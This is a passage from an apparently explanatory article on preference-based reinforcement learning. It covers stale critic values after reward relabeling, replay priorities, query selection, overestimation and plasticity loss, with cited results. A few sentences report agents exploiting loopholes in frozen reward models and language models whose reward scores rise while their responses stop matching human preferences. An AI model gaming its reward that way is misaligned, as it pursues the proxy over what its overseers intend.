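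Nobody appears to have published this comparison for a preference-based agent. Metcalf and colleagues came closest on the reward side by tracking how much predicted rewards vary between updates, but they didn't track values. In *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) use the critic's outputs to decide when to reset the reward model and its Q-function, because they found that a model can overfit to early feedback and overestimate. They report better performance than existing methods, but their method also selects queries differently, and performance doesn't measure how much old value a reset removed. Saving the critic's estimates before each reset and again after the new critic converges would supply much of the missing data.

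ChooseBox, a small grid task built by Störck and colleagues, would be a simpler place to start. The agent picks up one of two boxes, and the rewards flip at fixed times, so the task closely resembles the two-path example. Their off-policy agents kept the old rewards in the buffer after each flip, so the published results don't separate the effect of stale labels from that of stale values in the critic. Relabeling the buffer at every flip would remove the effect of stale labels, and the task is small enough to compute the correct values exactly.

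## What do old transitions still carry once their rewards are current?

The states and actions in a relabeled buffer still come from policies that pursued earlier rewards, so the buffer contains many examples of behavior that scored well under those rewards. If the walker's second reward model favored standing upright, the buffer contains thousands of steps of standing. Relabeling correctly gives these steps low rewards but doesn't make them less common.

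PEBBLE samples uniformly, so each period of training has the same share of a batch as it has of the buffer. Just after the walker's tenth and last session, when the buffer holds 190,000 transitions, an average batch of 1,024 looks like this:

| Reward the agent was pursuing | Transitions in the buffer | Transitions in a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (exploration phase) | 10,000 | 54 |
| Reward models 1 to 3 | 60,000 | 323 |
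| Reward models 4 to 6 | 60,000 | 323 |
| Reward models 7 to 9 | 60,000 | 323 |

The last ten episodes are the best record of how the walker moves now, but they supply 54 transitions, no more than the exploration phase, when the agent had no task.

The algorithm has also had much longer to train on the older transitions. If it takes one gradient step per time step, then by the tenth session it has drawn a transition stored at step 10,000 about 3,000 times and one stored at step 180,000 about 55 times. All of those draws used rewards that the tenth session replaces.

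These proportions affect the values the critic learns, because a network uses the same weights for every state and its loss is averaged over the batch. It therefore fits common transitions more closely than rare ones. In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the proportions would affect only how fast each entry learned. Suppose an early lurch is worth 40 under the newest reward model and a later stride is worth 60, but the postures are so alike that the network gives them the same value. If 90% of the draws are lurches, the critic settles on 42 for both, whereas equal numbers would give 50. This happens even though 40 and 60 are both correct and neither label is stale.

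The actor loss is an average over the same stored states, so much of the policy's training is also on states the walker now rarely visits.

Old actions do less harm in one-step Bellman targets than in multi-step returns. A one-step target uses the stored action only for its outcome and takes the next action from the current policy. A multi-step return also includes rewards from later stored actions, which the current policy might not have taken. Suppose the buffer contains a step forward followed by two steps of standing still, and the current policy would have kept shuffling. If the newest reward model gives 0.1 for standing and 0.5 for shuffling, then with a discount factor of 0.99, the rewards in a three-step target are 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.4 ≈ 0.79 lower than the current policy would have earned. Relabeling can't correct this, because the rewards are right for what the walker did.

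### Priorities from an earlier reward

Ibarz and colleagues used prioritized replay, which favors transitions with a large critic error, the gap between the Bellman target and the critic's estimate. The algorithm computes this error only when it adds or draws a transition. A reward update can change the error of every transition at once, but each stored priority stays the same until that transition is next drawn.

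In the earlier example of a fork between two paths, the last steps of A and B have the largest errors after the refit, and the critic has to correct those errors before the ones along the rest of either path. But the critic had converged before the refit, so the stored priorities of those last steps are still close to 0.

Suppose a transition's stored error is 0.01 and its true error is 1. Ibarz and colleagues raised priorities to the power 0.5, so the algorithm would draw the transition a tenth as often as it should. They also weighted rarely drawn transitions more heavily in the loss, with an exponent of 0.4, so each draw would count about 2.5 times as much. The transition would then have about a quarter of its proper influence.

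The delay can be long. With 800,000 draws between reward updates and a million transitions in a full buffer, even uniform sampling in the Atari runs would miss about 45% of the transitions before the next update. A transition drawn at a tenth of the average rate has a 92% chance of being missed in that interval. A full buffer discards each transition after about ten reward updates, so about 45% of these low-priority transitions would be discarded without ever being redrawn.

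A priority that is too high does little damage, because the algorithm soon draws the transition, computes a small error and lowers the priority. One that is too low can persist, because the algorithm has to draw the transition to correct it. Priorities also go out of date in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the critic changes between draws, but a reward update affects the whole buffer at once.

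Outdated priorities matter little for the expert recordings, because Ibarz and colleagues added a fixed bonus of 3 to the priority of every expert transition. That bonus was probably far larger than the typical error, given how small they kept the rewards. If a refit raised an expert transition's error from 0.05 to 0.5, the probability of drawing it should rise by only about 7%.

Recomputing every priority after a refit takes one pass over the buffer. Each transition's error is calculated from the new reward, the critic's estimate for the stored action and the estimate for the next state. In the Atari setup, that means a million error calculations after every reward update, compared with 800,000 during the training that follows, although the refresh needs no gradients. For a walker with 190,000 transitions, the pass would add less than 1% to the 20.5 million error calculations between sessions.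 The refresh would also matter less there, because the algorithm draws each transition about 100 times before the next session.

An approximation takes less computation. Relabeling changes only the reward in the error r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a), so an implementer who stores the error with its sign can update it by adding the new reward minus the old one. An algorithm that rewrites the buffer already has both rewards. The result still ignores any change in the critic since the transition was last drawn, but it would give the last steps of A and B the high priorities they need.

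A related problem arises in language models, where each stored item is a whole generated text. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes prioritized replay as built for "millions of small refreshable transitions" and says the policy drifts so quickly that even recent texts can be substantially out of date.

Ibarz and colleagues report no test with refreshed priorities, so the size of the effect on their agents' scores is unknown.

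### Comparing clips the agent no longer produces

The buffer also supplies the clips that the rater compares. If most of its transitions come from earlier policies, many of the clips do too, and the rater may spend time judging behavior that the agent no longer shows.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a mismatch between the clips and the current policy explains why elaborate ways of choosing informative clips often did little better than random choice in earlier work. A clip on which the reward networks disagree may help improve the reward model overall, but if the current policy never visits the states in it, the improvement hardly affects what the agent learns next.

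They first show the problem on a small navigation task, where an agent must cross a plane from (1, 1) to (10, 10). A scripted rater compares one pair of five-step segments per session, for eight sessions. The segments that PEBBLE chose at random or by disagreement typically lay outside the region that the current policy visited. The agent learned much better when PEBBLE chose recently collected segments. The true reward was minus the distance to the goal, and the reward learned from recent segments differed from it but penalized detours more strictly.

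On three locomotion tasks, Hu and colleagues also computed how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the queried segments. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE and rose substantially when the queries used recent segments. This increase is almost guaranteed, since recent segments come from policies much like the current one. Performance also rose, which is better evidence that recent segments help.

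Query-Policy Alignment (QPA) chooses clips at random from the latest trajectories, usually the last ten, while the standard B-Pref setup it builds on keeps 100. Heo and colleagues' 2026 method also takes the current policy into account when selecting queries. QPA uses one reward network instead of three, and cuts each compared pair into 20 pairs of shorter snippets to get more training data from every label.

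Hu and colleagues found that performance declined when they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the entire replay buffer, which gives some support to the case against old clips. They also tried lists of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories. Shorter lists generally did well, while a list of 50 brought no improvement on Quadruped-run. However, two clips from a very short list are likely to be similar, so comparing them is less informative.

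### Hybrid replay

QPA also draws half of each of the critic's training batches from the whole buffer and half from the short list of recent trajectories, which Hu and colleagues call hybrid experience replay. It still relabels the whole buffer after every refit, so the critic trains more often on recent transitions without using stale labels.

For the walker just after its tenth session, the last ten episodes would supply about 539 of the 1,024 transitions in a batch, up from 54. Each recent transition would be 20 times as likely to appear as an older one. The algorithm would draw older transitions half as often as before, but still about 50 times each before the next session. At the second session, when the buffer holds only 30,000 transitions, a recent transition would be 4 times as likely to appear as an older one.

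Hu and colleagues justify the focus on recent behavior with an error bound. Let ε_r be the reward model's average error over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and let ε_Q be the critic's average error, over the same states and actions, in estimating values under that reward model. The critic's average error relative to the true values is then at most

ε_r/(1 − γ) + ε_Q

At γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.02 contributes up to 2. The bound doesn't include errors in states the policy never visits, which is the argument for focusing both labels and training batches on the states it does visit. The derivation assumes that the mix of states stays the same from one step to the next, as it roughly does in a steady gait.

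The bound covers the critic's accuracy on actions the agent already takes. To improve, the policy also has to compare those actions with ones it rarely takes, and a critic can satisfy the bound while being badly wrong about the rare ones. Soft actor-critic's randomness helps because it makes the agent try some alternatives. Hu and colleagues removed the bonus for randomness and found that it had played an important role in QPA's performance.

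They tested QPA on six locomotion tasks and three Meta-world tasks, with scripted raters and five runs per method. The final results below are means and standard deviations, with Meta-world scores as success rates:

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | QPA | Soft actor-critic, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
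| Cheetah-run | 100 | 521 ± 162 | 653 ± 109 | 812 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Quadruped-run | 1,000 | 410 ± 114 | 496 ± 139 | 660 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door-unlock | 2,000 | 74% ± 38 | 80% ± 38 | 100% |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |

QPA has a higher mean than PEBBLE on every task, and it also beat SURF on all nine. The advantage is clear on Walker-walk, but on Quadruped-walk and the Meta-world tasks it is much smaller than the spread between results, so five runs aren't enough to establish it. The advantage tends to shrink with more labels. On Walker-walk, Hu and colleagues report a lead over PEBBLE of 467 points with 60 comparisons and 292 with 150. QPA also beat PEBBLE on Cheetah-run with 100 comparisons from two real people.

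These scores don't isolate the effect of hybrid replay, because QPA differs from PEBBLE in several other ways. Two ablations come closer to isolating it, though Hu and colleagues published both as learning curves without final scores.

One ablation added recent queries and hybrid replay to PEBBLE in turn. Recent queries improved results, and hybrid replay by itself improved them slightly on some tasks. Hu and colleagues call the combination of the two indispensable.

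Another experiment kept the rest of QPA and varied the fraction of each batch that came from recent trajectories. Performance was lower with a fraction of 0, which is ordinary uniform replay, than with the standard 0.5. Raising the fraction to 0.8 made little difference. No result was reported for a fraction of 1, which would have shown how much removing old data hurts performance.

Drawing recent transitions more often plausibly has a modest effect, because much of the delay in correcting old value estimates comes from the slow target network. It can help the critic fit its targets on those transitions, but it doesn't make the target network update faster.

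### Proximal Policy Exploration

A reward model that learns mostly from recent clips may be accurate only for recent behavior. Hu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this on the Quadruped, where QPA sometimes outperformed a baseline of soft actor-critic with the true reward early in training, then stopped improving after feedback ended. The policy may have moved to states that the last comparisons didn't cover, although they didn't test that explanation. When feedback continued throughout training, QPA often learned faster than this baseline.

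In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from the coverage of the preference dataset (the clips a rater has compared) rather than that of the replay buffer. They show that a reward model is reliable on trajectories that resemble the compared ones and less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Errors close to the current policy matter most because they directly misdirect its next updates.

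Proximal Policy Exploration (PPE) directs the agent to explore regions near its current policy where it has little data. It also selects queries from a mix of familiar and unfamiliar trajectories, so that new comparisons extend the reward model's coverage without reducing its accuracy on familiar trajectories. Zhu and colleagues report that on continuous control tasks, PPE used both feedback and environment steps more efficiently than the methods they compared it with.

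This need not conflict with QPA, where queries from the whole buffer made results worse. Old clips add variety from behavior the agent has left behind, whereas PPE looks for it in behavior the agent could soon adopt. *Optimizing Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper on an earlier version of PPE, combined policy-aligned queries with an effort to diversify feedback and found that the diversity substantially improved feedback efficiency.

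The coverage argument doesn't imply that old transitions should count less in the critic's training. A rater may well have compared clips from the walker's early falls, so the newest reward model may score those falls reliably. Its labels for the latest transitions may be worse, since no rater has seen anything like them. A transition's age is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its new label, and its distance from the nearest compared clip would be a better one.

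### Should old transitions count less?

A changing reward gives a reason to keep old data that doesn't apply when the reward is fixed, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A behavior that scored badly a hundred episodes ago may be the best one in the buffer after a refit. Suppose the agent at the fork tried path B only during its exploration phase. When the rater starts to prefer B, the critic can learn B's new value only from those few old transitions.

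Old transitions also record mistakes that a competent agent no longer makes, such as the walker's early falls. Replacing this data would require making the walker fall again.

The argument for favoring recent data is that it is more relevant to the current policy. The critic's errors on current behavior affect the policy immediately, and late in training a uniform batch contains few examples of that behavior. If raters also see mainly recent clips, as in QPA, recent transitions tend to have more accurate rewards too.

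Hu and colleagues' results favor keeping the whole buffer but sampling recent transitions more often while feedback continues. They returned to uniform replay once feedback ended. The evidence that recent queries help is much stronger than the evidence that recent batches help, and neither ablation measured whether hybrid replay removed old value from the critic or only improved its fit to current behavior.

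An experiment by Ibarz and colleagues suggests that old experience may do little harm overall. They took the reward model from their best run on each Atari game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch. This agent had no transitions from policies trained on earlier rewards, no outdated priorities and no old values in its critic. Yet it did not score significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained while the reward model was still changing.

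Freezing the reward model confounds the comparison, because raters can't correct any loopholes the new agent finds. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agent found such loopholes and scored much worse, which could have hidden some benefit from starting afresh. A large benefit would have been easier to notice in the other six games, where scores didn't collapse in this way.

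## Why can value learning stay unstable when every label is current?

Relabeling gives the critic up-to-date rewards, but it changes them all at once. Between refits, the walker adds one transition at a time to its buffer, so new information reaches the critic gradually. At the tenth session, relabeling can change the reward on all 190,000 stored transitions before the next gradient step.

After the reward model is refit, the critic's loss is a poor guide to how wrong its values are. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the critic has converged, so that its error r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a) averages zero everywhere in the buffer. Relabeling changes the error on each transition by the new reward minus the old one. If the refit lowers every reward by 0.05, the squared-error loss rises by only 0.0025, but every value has to fall by 5. If the refit raises or lowers each reward by 0.5 at random, the loss rises by 0.25,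 a hundred times as much, but a typical value has to move by only about 3.5 because many of the changes cancel along a path.

Bootstrapping passes each error in the critic's value estimates back to earlier states. If the policy is fixed and the critic stores a separate value for every state and action, it corrects these errors in a predictable time. Real training is less predictable because the policy changes in response to the critic's errors while the critic is still correcting them.

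### A drop at the first relabeling

The most direct evidence of trouble at a relabeling in preference-based learning comes from the switch from the novelty reward to the first learned reward. To test *RIME*, a method for coping with wrong preference labels, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained agents on novelty for 20,000 steps, then switched to a reward learned from preferences, 30% of which were wrong. Performance fell sharply at the switch on Walker-walk and Quadruped-walk.

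Old value estimates in the critic can't explain this drop because, according to Cheng and colleagues, PEBBLE resets the critic after the exploration phase and keeps only the policy. They argue that the new critic learns from an inaccurate reward model and misdirects the policy's updates, erasing what the policy learned during exploration.

Their remedy, which they call a warm start, makes the switch less abrupt. During exploration, they train the reward model to predict the novelty reward, scaled to between −1 and 1. The agent then keeps its critic as well as its policy, because both agree with the reward model at the start of the first session. The drop was smaller and the agent recovered faster.

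The effect on later scores was less consistent. On Walker-walk with 30% wrong labels, adding the warm start to PEBBLE raised the average return from 431 to 483, well within the spread of the five runs. When the method also filtered out suspect labels and flipped the least plausible ones, the warm start raised the return from 457 to 741. A better starting reward model also makes wrong labels easier to detect, so smoother value learning may account for only part of that gain. The experiment shows a drop at the first relabeling under noisy labels, but it didn't measure the critic's errors then or at later sessions.

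### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Overestimation begins with ordinary noise. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Neither estimate is too high on average. But an agent that takes the higher one gets this:

| Estimate for first action | Estimate for second action | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 |
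| 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 |

The last column averages 11, although both actions are worth 10. The bias grows with the number of actions, because the highest estimate is more likely to include a large positive error.

DQN puts this maximum straight into its Bellman target, so the bias from one step enters the estimate for the step before. With errors of only ±0.2, choosing the higher of two estimates adds 0.1 on average. If fresh errors of that size occur at every step, the accumulated bias b settles where

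b = γ(b + 0.1)

At γ = 0.99, b is 9.9, so an action worth 10 would get an estimate of almost 20. This is a bad case because it assumes that the actions are equally good and the errors are independent. If one action were better by more than 0.4, the agent would always choose it and there would be no bias.

The actor in soft actor-critic has much the same effect as taking an explicit maximum. It shifts the policy toward actions with high value estimates, including those that are high by mistake, and the critic then uses the policy's actions to compute its next targets.

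Changes in the reward model can add to the critic's overestimation bias even when rewards are as likely to rise as to fall. Suppose the critic correctly values two actions at 60, but the buffer contains only one of them. If a refit lowers both correct values to 55 and the critic corrects only the stored action, the policy moves to the missing action, which the critic now overrates by 5. If the refit instead raises both values to 65, the policy moves to the stored action, whose estimate is correct. On average, the critic overrates the chosen action by 2.5. The bias would be smaller if the network also adjusted its estimate for the missing action.

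*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists Double DQN, TD3 and CQL as methods that address overestimation by improving the critic. Double DQN uses one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. TD3, like soft actor-critic, trains two critics and takes the lower estimate. CQL trains the critic to give lower values to actions that the data don't support.

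Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates works well if their errors are independent. In the example with errors of ±0.2, choosing the action with the higher minimum changes the average bias from +0.1 to −0.025.

### Errors that both critics share

When the reward model overrates a behavior, both critics learn from the same inflated labels. If it gives a shuffling gait 0.05 too much reward at every step, both critics will eventually overrate that gait by 5, so the minimum of their estimates will also be 5 too high.

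The error in a value estimate therefore has two parts, the reward model's and the critic's own, as in the bound that Hu and colleagues used. To see how they combine, suppose ten actions have the same true value and both kinds of error are independent and normally distributed:

| Source of error | Standard deviation | Average overestimate of the highest-rated action |
|---|---|---|
| Critic only | 4 | 6.2 |
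| Reward model only | 3 | 4.6 |
| Both | 5 | 7.7 |

Reward error and critic error together cause a smaller overestimate than the sum of what each would cause alone, because the action with the largest reward error is usually not the one with the largest critic error. For the same reason, a perfect critic would lower the overestimate from 7.7 only to 4.6.

*OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from a fixed dataset, describes this as a particular weakness of preference learning, because labels are few and each is a single binary answer. It lowers the discount factor for transitions whose value estimates vary the most. A reward error of 0.05 at every step adds 5 to a value at γ = 0.99 but only 1 at γ = 0.95. The lower discount factor also reduces the weight of genuine rewards in the distant future.

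### From the actor to the next queries

The agent corrects some of the critic's mistakes by acting on them. If the critic overrates a lunge, the walker lunges, falls to the floor, and stores the transition, from which the critic can learn what follows a lunge. But if the reward model also overrates lying on the floor, the new transition gets an inflated label, and more such experience reinforces the high value. That error lasts until a rater compares the relevant clips and the reward model is refitted.

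How soon this happens depends on where the queried clips come from. Suppose the walker adopts an overrated gait just after the ninth session and keeps it until the tenth. The gait then fills 20,000 of the 190,000 transitions in the buffer. If PEBBLE draws clips at random from the whole buffer, about 20% of pairs include at least one clip of the gait, or 28 pairs in a session of 140 comparisons and 8 in a session of 40. If the clips came only from the latest ten episodes, every pair would show it. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods avoid this mismatch between queries and policy because they compare clips from the current policy.

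The loop can help or harm. If a rater sees the overrated gait next to a better one, the next reward model can correct the mistake. If the policy has become so poor that both clips show the walker thrashing on the floor, the comparison provides little information about walking. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the harmful case, in which too few labels lead to an inaccurate reward model, the critic adds its own overestimates, and the resulting policy produces worse data for the next round.

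Experiments in preference-based learning support separate links in this loop. Hu and colleagues found that queries often showed behavior the current policy had abandoned, and that queries about recent behavior improved results. Ibarz and colleagues saw agents exploit a reward model until new comparisons corrected it. No experiment here traces a critic error through the policy and the queries to the next reward model, so the full loop remains an inference.

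*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes what can happen when a language model is trained without new comparisons. The model's responses become less and less like those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores keep rising while the responses stop matching human preferences. This happens without any relabeling, so keeping the reward model fixed does not guarantee that the language model won't exploit it.

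### SEER and STAR

Bai and colleagues designed their 2024 method, SEER, to reduce both kinds of error. *STAR*, by Bai, Zhao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025), is almost certainly a later version. It lists all eight of the first paper's authors, the two methods use the same equations, and their scores on all twelve offline datasets are identical, including the standard deviations. The later paper doesn't cite the earlier one. The two are best treated as one line of work, not as independent replications.

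Both versions keep PEBBLE's relabeling and add a second, conservative value estimate, Q̂, based on actions in the buffer. Suppose the agent has tried two actions in a state, with estimated values of 10 and 8, and the critic estimates 14 for a third, untried action. An ordinary maximum puts 14 into the target, while Q̂ uses 10, the maximum over the two tried actions.

For tasks with a small set of actions, Bai and colleagues store the buffer as a graph, in which states are points and actions are the connections between them. They update Q̂ in reverse order, from later states to earlier ones, so a new reward can travel back along a path quickly after relabeling. For continuous actions, such as the walker's joint commands, a neural network learns Q̂ with a softened maximum. Its strength depends on a parameter β. A very large β gives the average of the values and a β close to zero gives their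 maximum, which is how this formula behaves:

β log E[exp(Q/β)]

With two equally common actions worth 10 and 8, it gives 9.43 at β = 1.

The main critic still learns in the usual way. Q̂ affects the policy through a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from actions with high Q̂ values. Bai and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of states and actions, Q̂ converges to a value no higher than the ordinary optimal one. However, both values are based on the same rewards, so if the reward model assigns too much reward to a behavior that the buffer covers well, Q̂ overestimates that behavior's value too.

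The other half of the method is meant to make the reward model less overconfident. Instead of training it to predict the preferred clip with probability 1, Bai and colleagues train it toward 1 − ε. They called this label smoothing in 2024 and preference margin regularization in 2025. The best difference between the two clips' total rewards is then finite:

R_A − R_B = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.05, the difference is 2.94, the same limit that a 5% rate of rater mistakes would produce.

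Smoothing doesn't identify which labels are wrong. When Cheng and colleagues added it to PEBBLE with 30% wrong labels, the average return on Walker-walk was 425, compared with 431 without it. The published gains from SEER and STAR in online training were measured with scripted raters that make no mistakes.

### Did the critic become more accurate?

The 2025 paper includes a rare direct check of value estimates in preference-based learning. On Cheetah-run, Bai and colleagues compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states during training with the discounted return that the current policy earned under the true reward. The critic's estimates were too high by 32% with SURF, 25% with MRN (a 2022 method that tunes the reward model to improve the critic), and 7% with STAR.

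The comparison mixes reward errors with critic errors, because the critic was trained on the learned reward and the return used the true one. An arbitrary offset in the learned reward would shift the critic's estimate without making it less accurate for the reward it was trained on. STAR's smoothing also limits the scale of the rewards, which could explain part of the lower figure.

Calculating the same policy's return under both the true reward and the learned reward would separate the critic's error from the reward model's. The critic's error is the gap between its estimate and the return under the learned reward, while the gap between the two returns comes from the reward model. Measuring both gaps just before and after each relabeling would also help, since a single average can hide a jump.

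The ablation suggests that both halves of the method matter:

| Task | STAR | Without smoothing | Without policy penalty | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah-run (return) | 713.5 | 609.2 | 579.7 | 491.5 |
| Window-open (success) | 65.0% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 10.0% |
| Sweep-into (success) | 81.2% | 59.7% | 51.4% | 41.6% |

On each task, removing the policy penalty reduced performance more than removing smoothing. On Window-open, removing both reduced performance by more than the sum of the two separate drops, as one would expect if reward errors and critic errors made each other worse. But on Sweep-into, the drop from removing both was smaller than that sum, so the table doesn't establish a general pattern.

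STAR's reported online gain of 34.8% is over MRN. Bai and colleagues divided each method's score by that of soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, then averaged over six tasks. STAR averaged 0.941, MRN 0.698 and PEBBLE 0.531. Most of the gain over MRN came from three Meta-world tasks, where STAR scored 63% higher, compared with 13% on the three locomotion tasks. Each result is an average of five runs.

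The offline gain of 29.7% is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues report it as an average improvement over state-of-the-art methods on D4RL, a collection of recorded control data, but don't say how they calculated it. In their table, STAR's D4RL average is about 4% above DTR's and 13% above PT's, two of the strongest earlier methods. On a second set of robot-arm tasks, STAR scored 77.0 and an older method, IPL, scored 79.3. The offline version also fits the reward model and labels the data only once, so this result can't show that STAR helps with changing rewards.

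### Networks that become harder to retrain

A critic may also lose plasticity, meaning that after training on a series of changing targets, it needs more updates than a fresh network to fit any new target, or fits it less well. Stale value, by contrast, is left over from an earlier reward. A critic could have both problems, and loss of plasticity would make the stale value last longer.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) demonstrates the effect without bootstrapping. The experimenters sampled states from a series of stored policies for the Atari game Up'n Down and measured the returns that followed. They then trained a network to predict the returns for one policy after another. Although the tasks were related, the network took longer to reduce its error on each new one unless the experimenters reinitialized it.

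A preference-based critic also has to learn a series of related value functions, ten for the walker and several hundred in some Meta-world runs. This similarity to the Atari experiment makes loss of plasticity plausible, but that experiment changed the states as well as the values, while relabeling changes the values of states already in the buffer.

Other work suggests that the early part of training matters most. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main reason agents that learn from images needed so much experience. If the critic didn't recover early, the loss became irreversible. The paper attributes the loss to early bootstrapped targets, which are based on a small amount of low-quality experience and change a great deal. In preference-based learning, the reward also changes during this stage.

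In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained soft actor-critic on three locomotion tasks with noisy observations or actions. To measure plasticity, they added a random offset to each of a network's current outputs and trained the network to match the shifted outputs for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the fraction of the initial error that this training removes, so a fall in error from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a plasticity of 0.8. They too found that plasticity fell most early on. Noise sped up the decline on harder tasks but sometimes helped preserve plasticity on easier ones.

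In the hardest settings, agents failed mainly because value learning became unstable and estimates diverged, rather than because they gradually lost plasticity. You therefore can't tell from a poor final score which of the two problems an agent had. The two can also be connected. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a 2024 finding by Lyle and colleagues that training toward targets with a large offset causes especially severe loss of plasticity. It is unknown whether a drifting reward offset has the same effect in preference-based learning.

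Switching to on-policy training might not help. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found plasticity loss there too, and some remedies that had worked in off-policy training failed. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical account in which changing data and targets weaken the gradients a network needs to adapt.

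*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) cautions that loss of plasticity may not limit performance in many of the relatively small environments that researchers use as benchmarks, though it conjectures that the problem will grow as tasks get harder.

As far as reported, none of these studies used a reward learned from preferences. Störck and colleagues came closer by reversing hand-written rewards during training, but their buffers kept the old rewards. An experimenter could easily add Bordne and Biedenkapp's test to a PEBBLE run by copying the critic after each feedback session and checking whether the copies become harder to train. No published study appears to have done this.

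The nearest result in preference-based learning concerns the reward model rather than value learning. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) trained a reward model on demonstrations, then switched to preferences at step 400,000. The model's gradients fell almost to zero and it stopped changing. Cheng and colleagues similarly switched from novelty scores to preferences, but their reward model kept learning. One possible reason is that they kept the novelty scores away from the limits of the tanh output, where gradients vanish. If so, the failure in *Residual Reward Models* may have come from saturated outputs rather than a general loss of plasticity.

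## What removes the value that relabeling leaves behind?

The most obvious remedy is more training. After each relabeling, an implementer can pause the agent and give the critic extra updates until its estimates match the new rewards. The calculation that left 61% of a uniform error on the Walker also gives the number of updates needed to shrink an error to a tenth of its size:

| Pattern of the error | Gradient steps needed |
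|---|---|
| The same in every state (λ = 1) | 92,100 |
| Different for walking and lying down (λ = 0.97) | 23,200 |
| Fades within a few steps (λ = 0.9) | 8,450 |

Two Walker sessions are ordinarily 20,000 gradient steps apart. Clearing a uniform error after all ten sessions would take 921,000 extra steps, in a run that might otherwise have 500,000. But a uniform error doesn't change which action looks best, so the implementer could stop after 23,200 steps and leave most of the error in place. If the target network moved 5% of the way toward the critic at each update instead of 0.5%, every figure in the table would fall to about a tenth of its value, provided the critic could still fit its targets.

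### Why more updates can backfire

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that too much training on early data can do lasting damage. They had a soft actor-critic agent collect 100 transitions on Quadruped-run, updated it 100,000 times on those transitions, and then returned to normal training. The agent still hadn't recovered almost a million transitions later. They call the tendency to overfit early experience the primacy bias.

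A long burst of updates at the walker's first session would be a milder version of the same experiment, with nearly as many updates but on 10,000 transitions instead of 100. With batches of 1,024, the algorithm would draw each transition about 9,400 times. By the tenth session the buffer holds 190,000 transitions, and the same burst would draw each one about 500 times, so extra updates are probably safer late in the feedback phase.

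Spreading the updates over the whole interval carries a similar risk. Nine updates per time step would reduce the uniform error left at the end of a Walker interval from 61% to about 1%. But soft actor-critic performed poorly on Quadruped-run when Nikishin and colleagues gave it nine updates per step. They used the benchmark's own fixed reward, so a changing reward can't have caused that.

More updates also can't correct an estimate if the buffer holds no transition that would change it. For example, the estimate of 0.81 stayed on path A when the path's third step was missing from the buffer.

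### Resetting the networks

A reset gives some or all of the networks new random weights and keeps the replay buffer. Every 200,000 steps, Nikishin and colleagues reset all of soft actor-critic's networks, including the policy, both critics and the target networks. In DrQ, which learns similar control tasks from images, they reset the last three of seven layers in the policy and critic. In SPR, which learns Atari games, they reset only the critic's final layer.

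| Algorithm | Tasks | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Soft actor-critic | Simulated robots, from physical measurements | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Simulated robots, from images | 569 | 762 |

Each score is the mean of the middle half of the results, using the best settings found for each version. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for soft actor-critic (389 to 609 without resets, 549 to 753 with them) but not for the other two. Resets helped soft actor-critic little on Cheetah-run, where it already succeeded, but raised its performance well above its earlier level on Hopper-hop and Humanoid-run.

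In one of their examples, a run of DrQ on Walker-stand, the critic's estimates became far too high, and hundreds of thousands of steps of ordinary training didn't bring them back to a normal size, even though the rewards were correct throughout. With resets, the agent learned a near-optimal policy. The wrong estimates came from unstable bootstrapping rather than an earlier reward, but reinitializing the weights removes an estimate regardless of its origin.

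The reset has to include the target network. Suppose the implementer reinitializes only the main critic in the fork example, just after the rater starts to prefer path B. The target network's estimate for the fifth step of path A is still 1, so the new critic's target for the fourth step is 0.9 times that. By fitting such targets, the new critic relearns the old values from the target network, including 0.9 for the fourth step and 0.656 for the first.

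Adam's running averages seem to matter much less. Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting the optimizer had almost no effect, which they attribute to how quickly its averages update. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, both standard protections against overfitting, did not overcome the primacy bias in their tests, so neither could replace resetting the network.

### Why a kept buffer makes recovery quick

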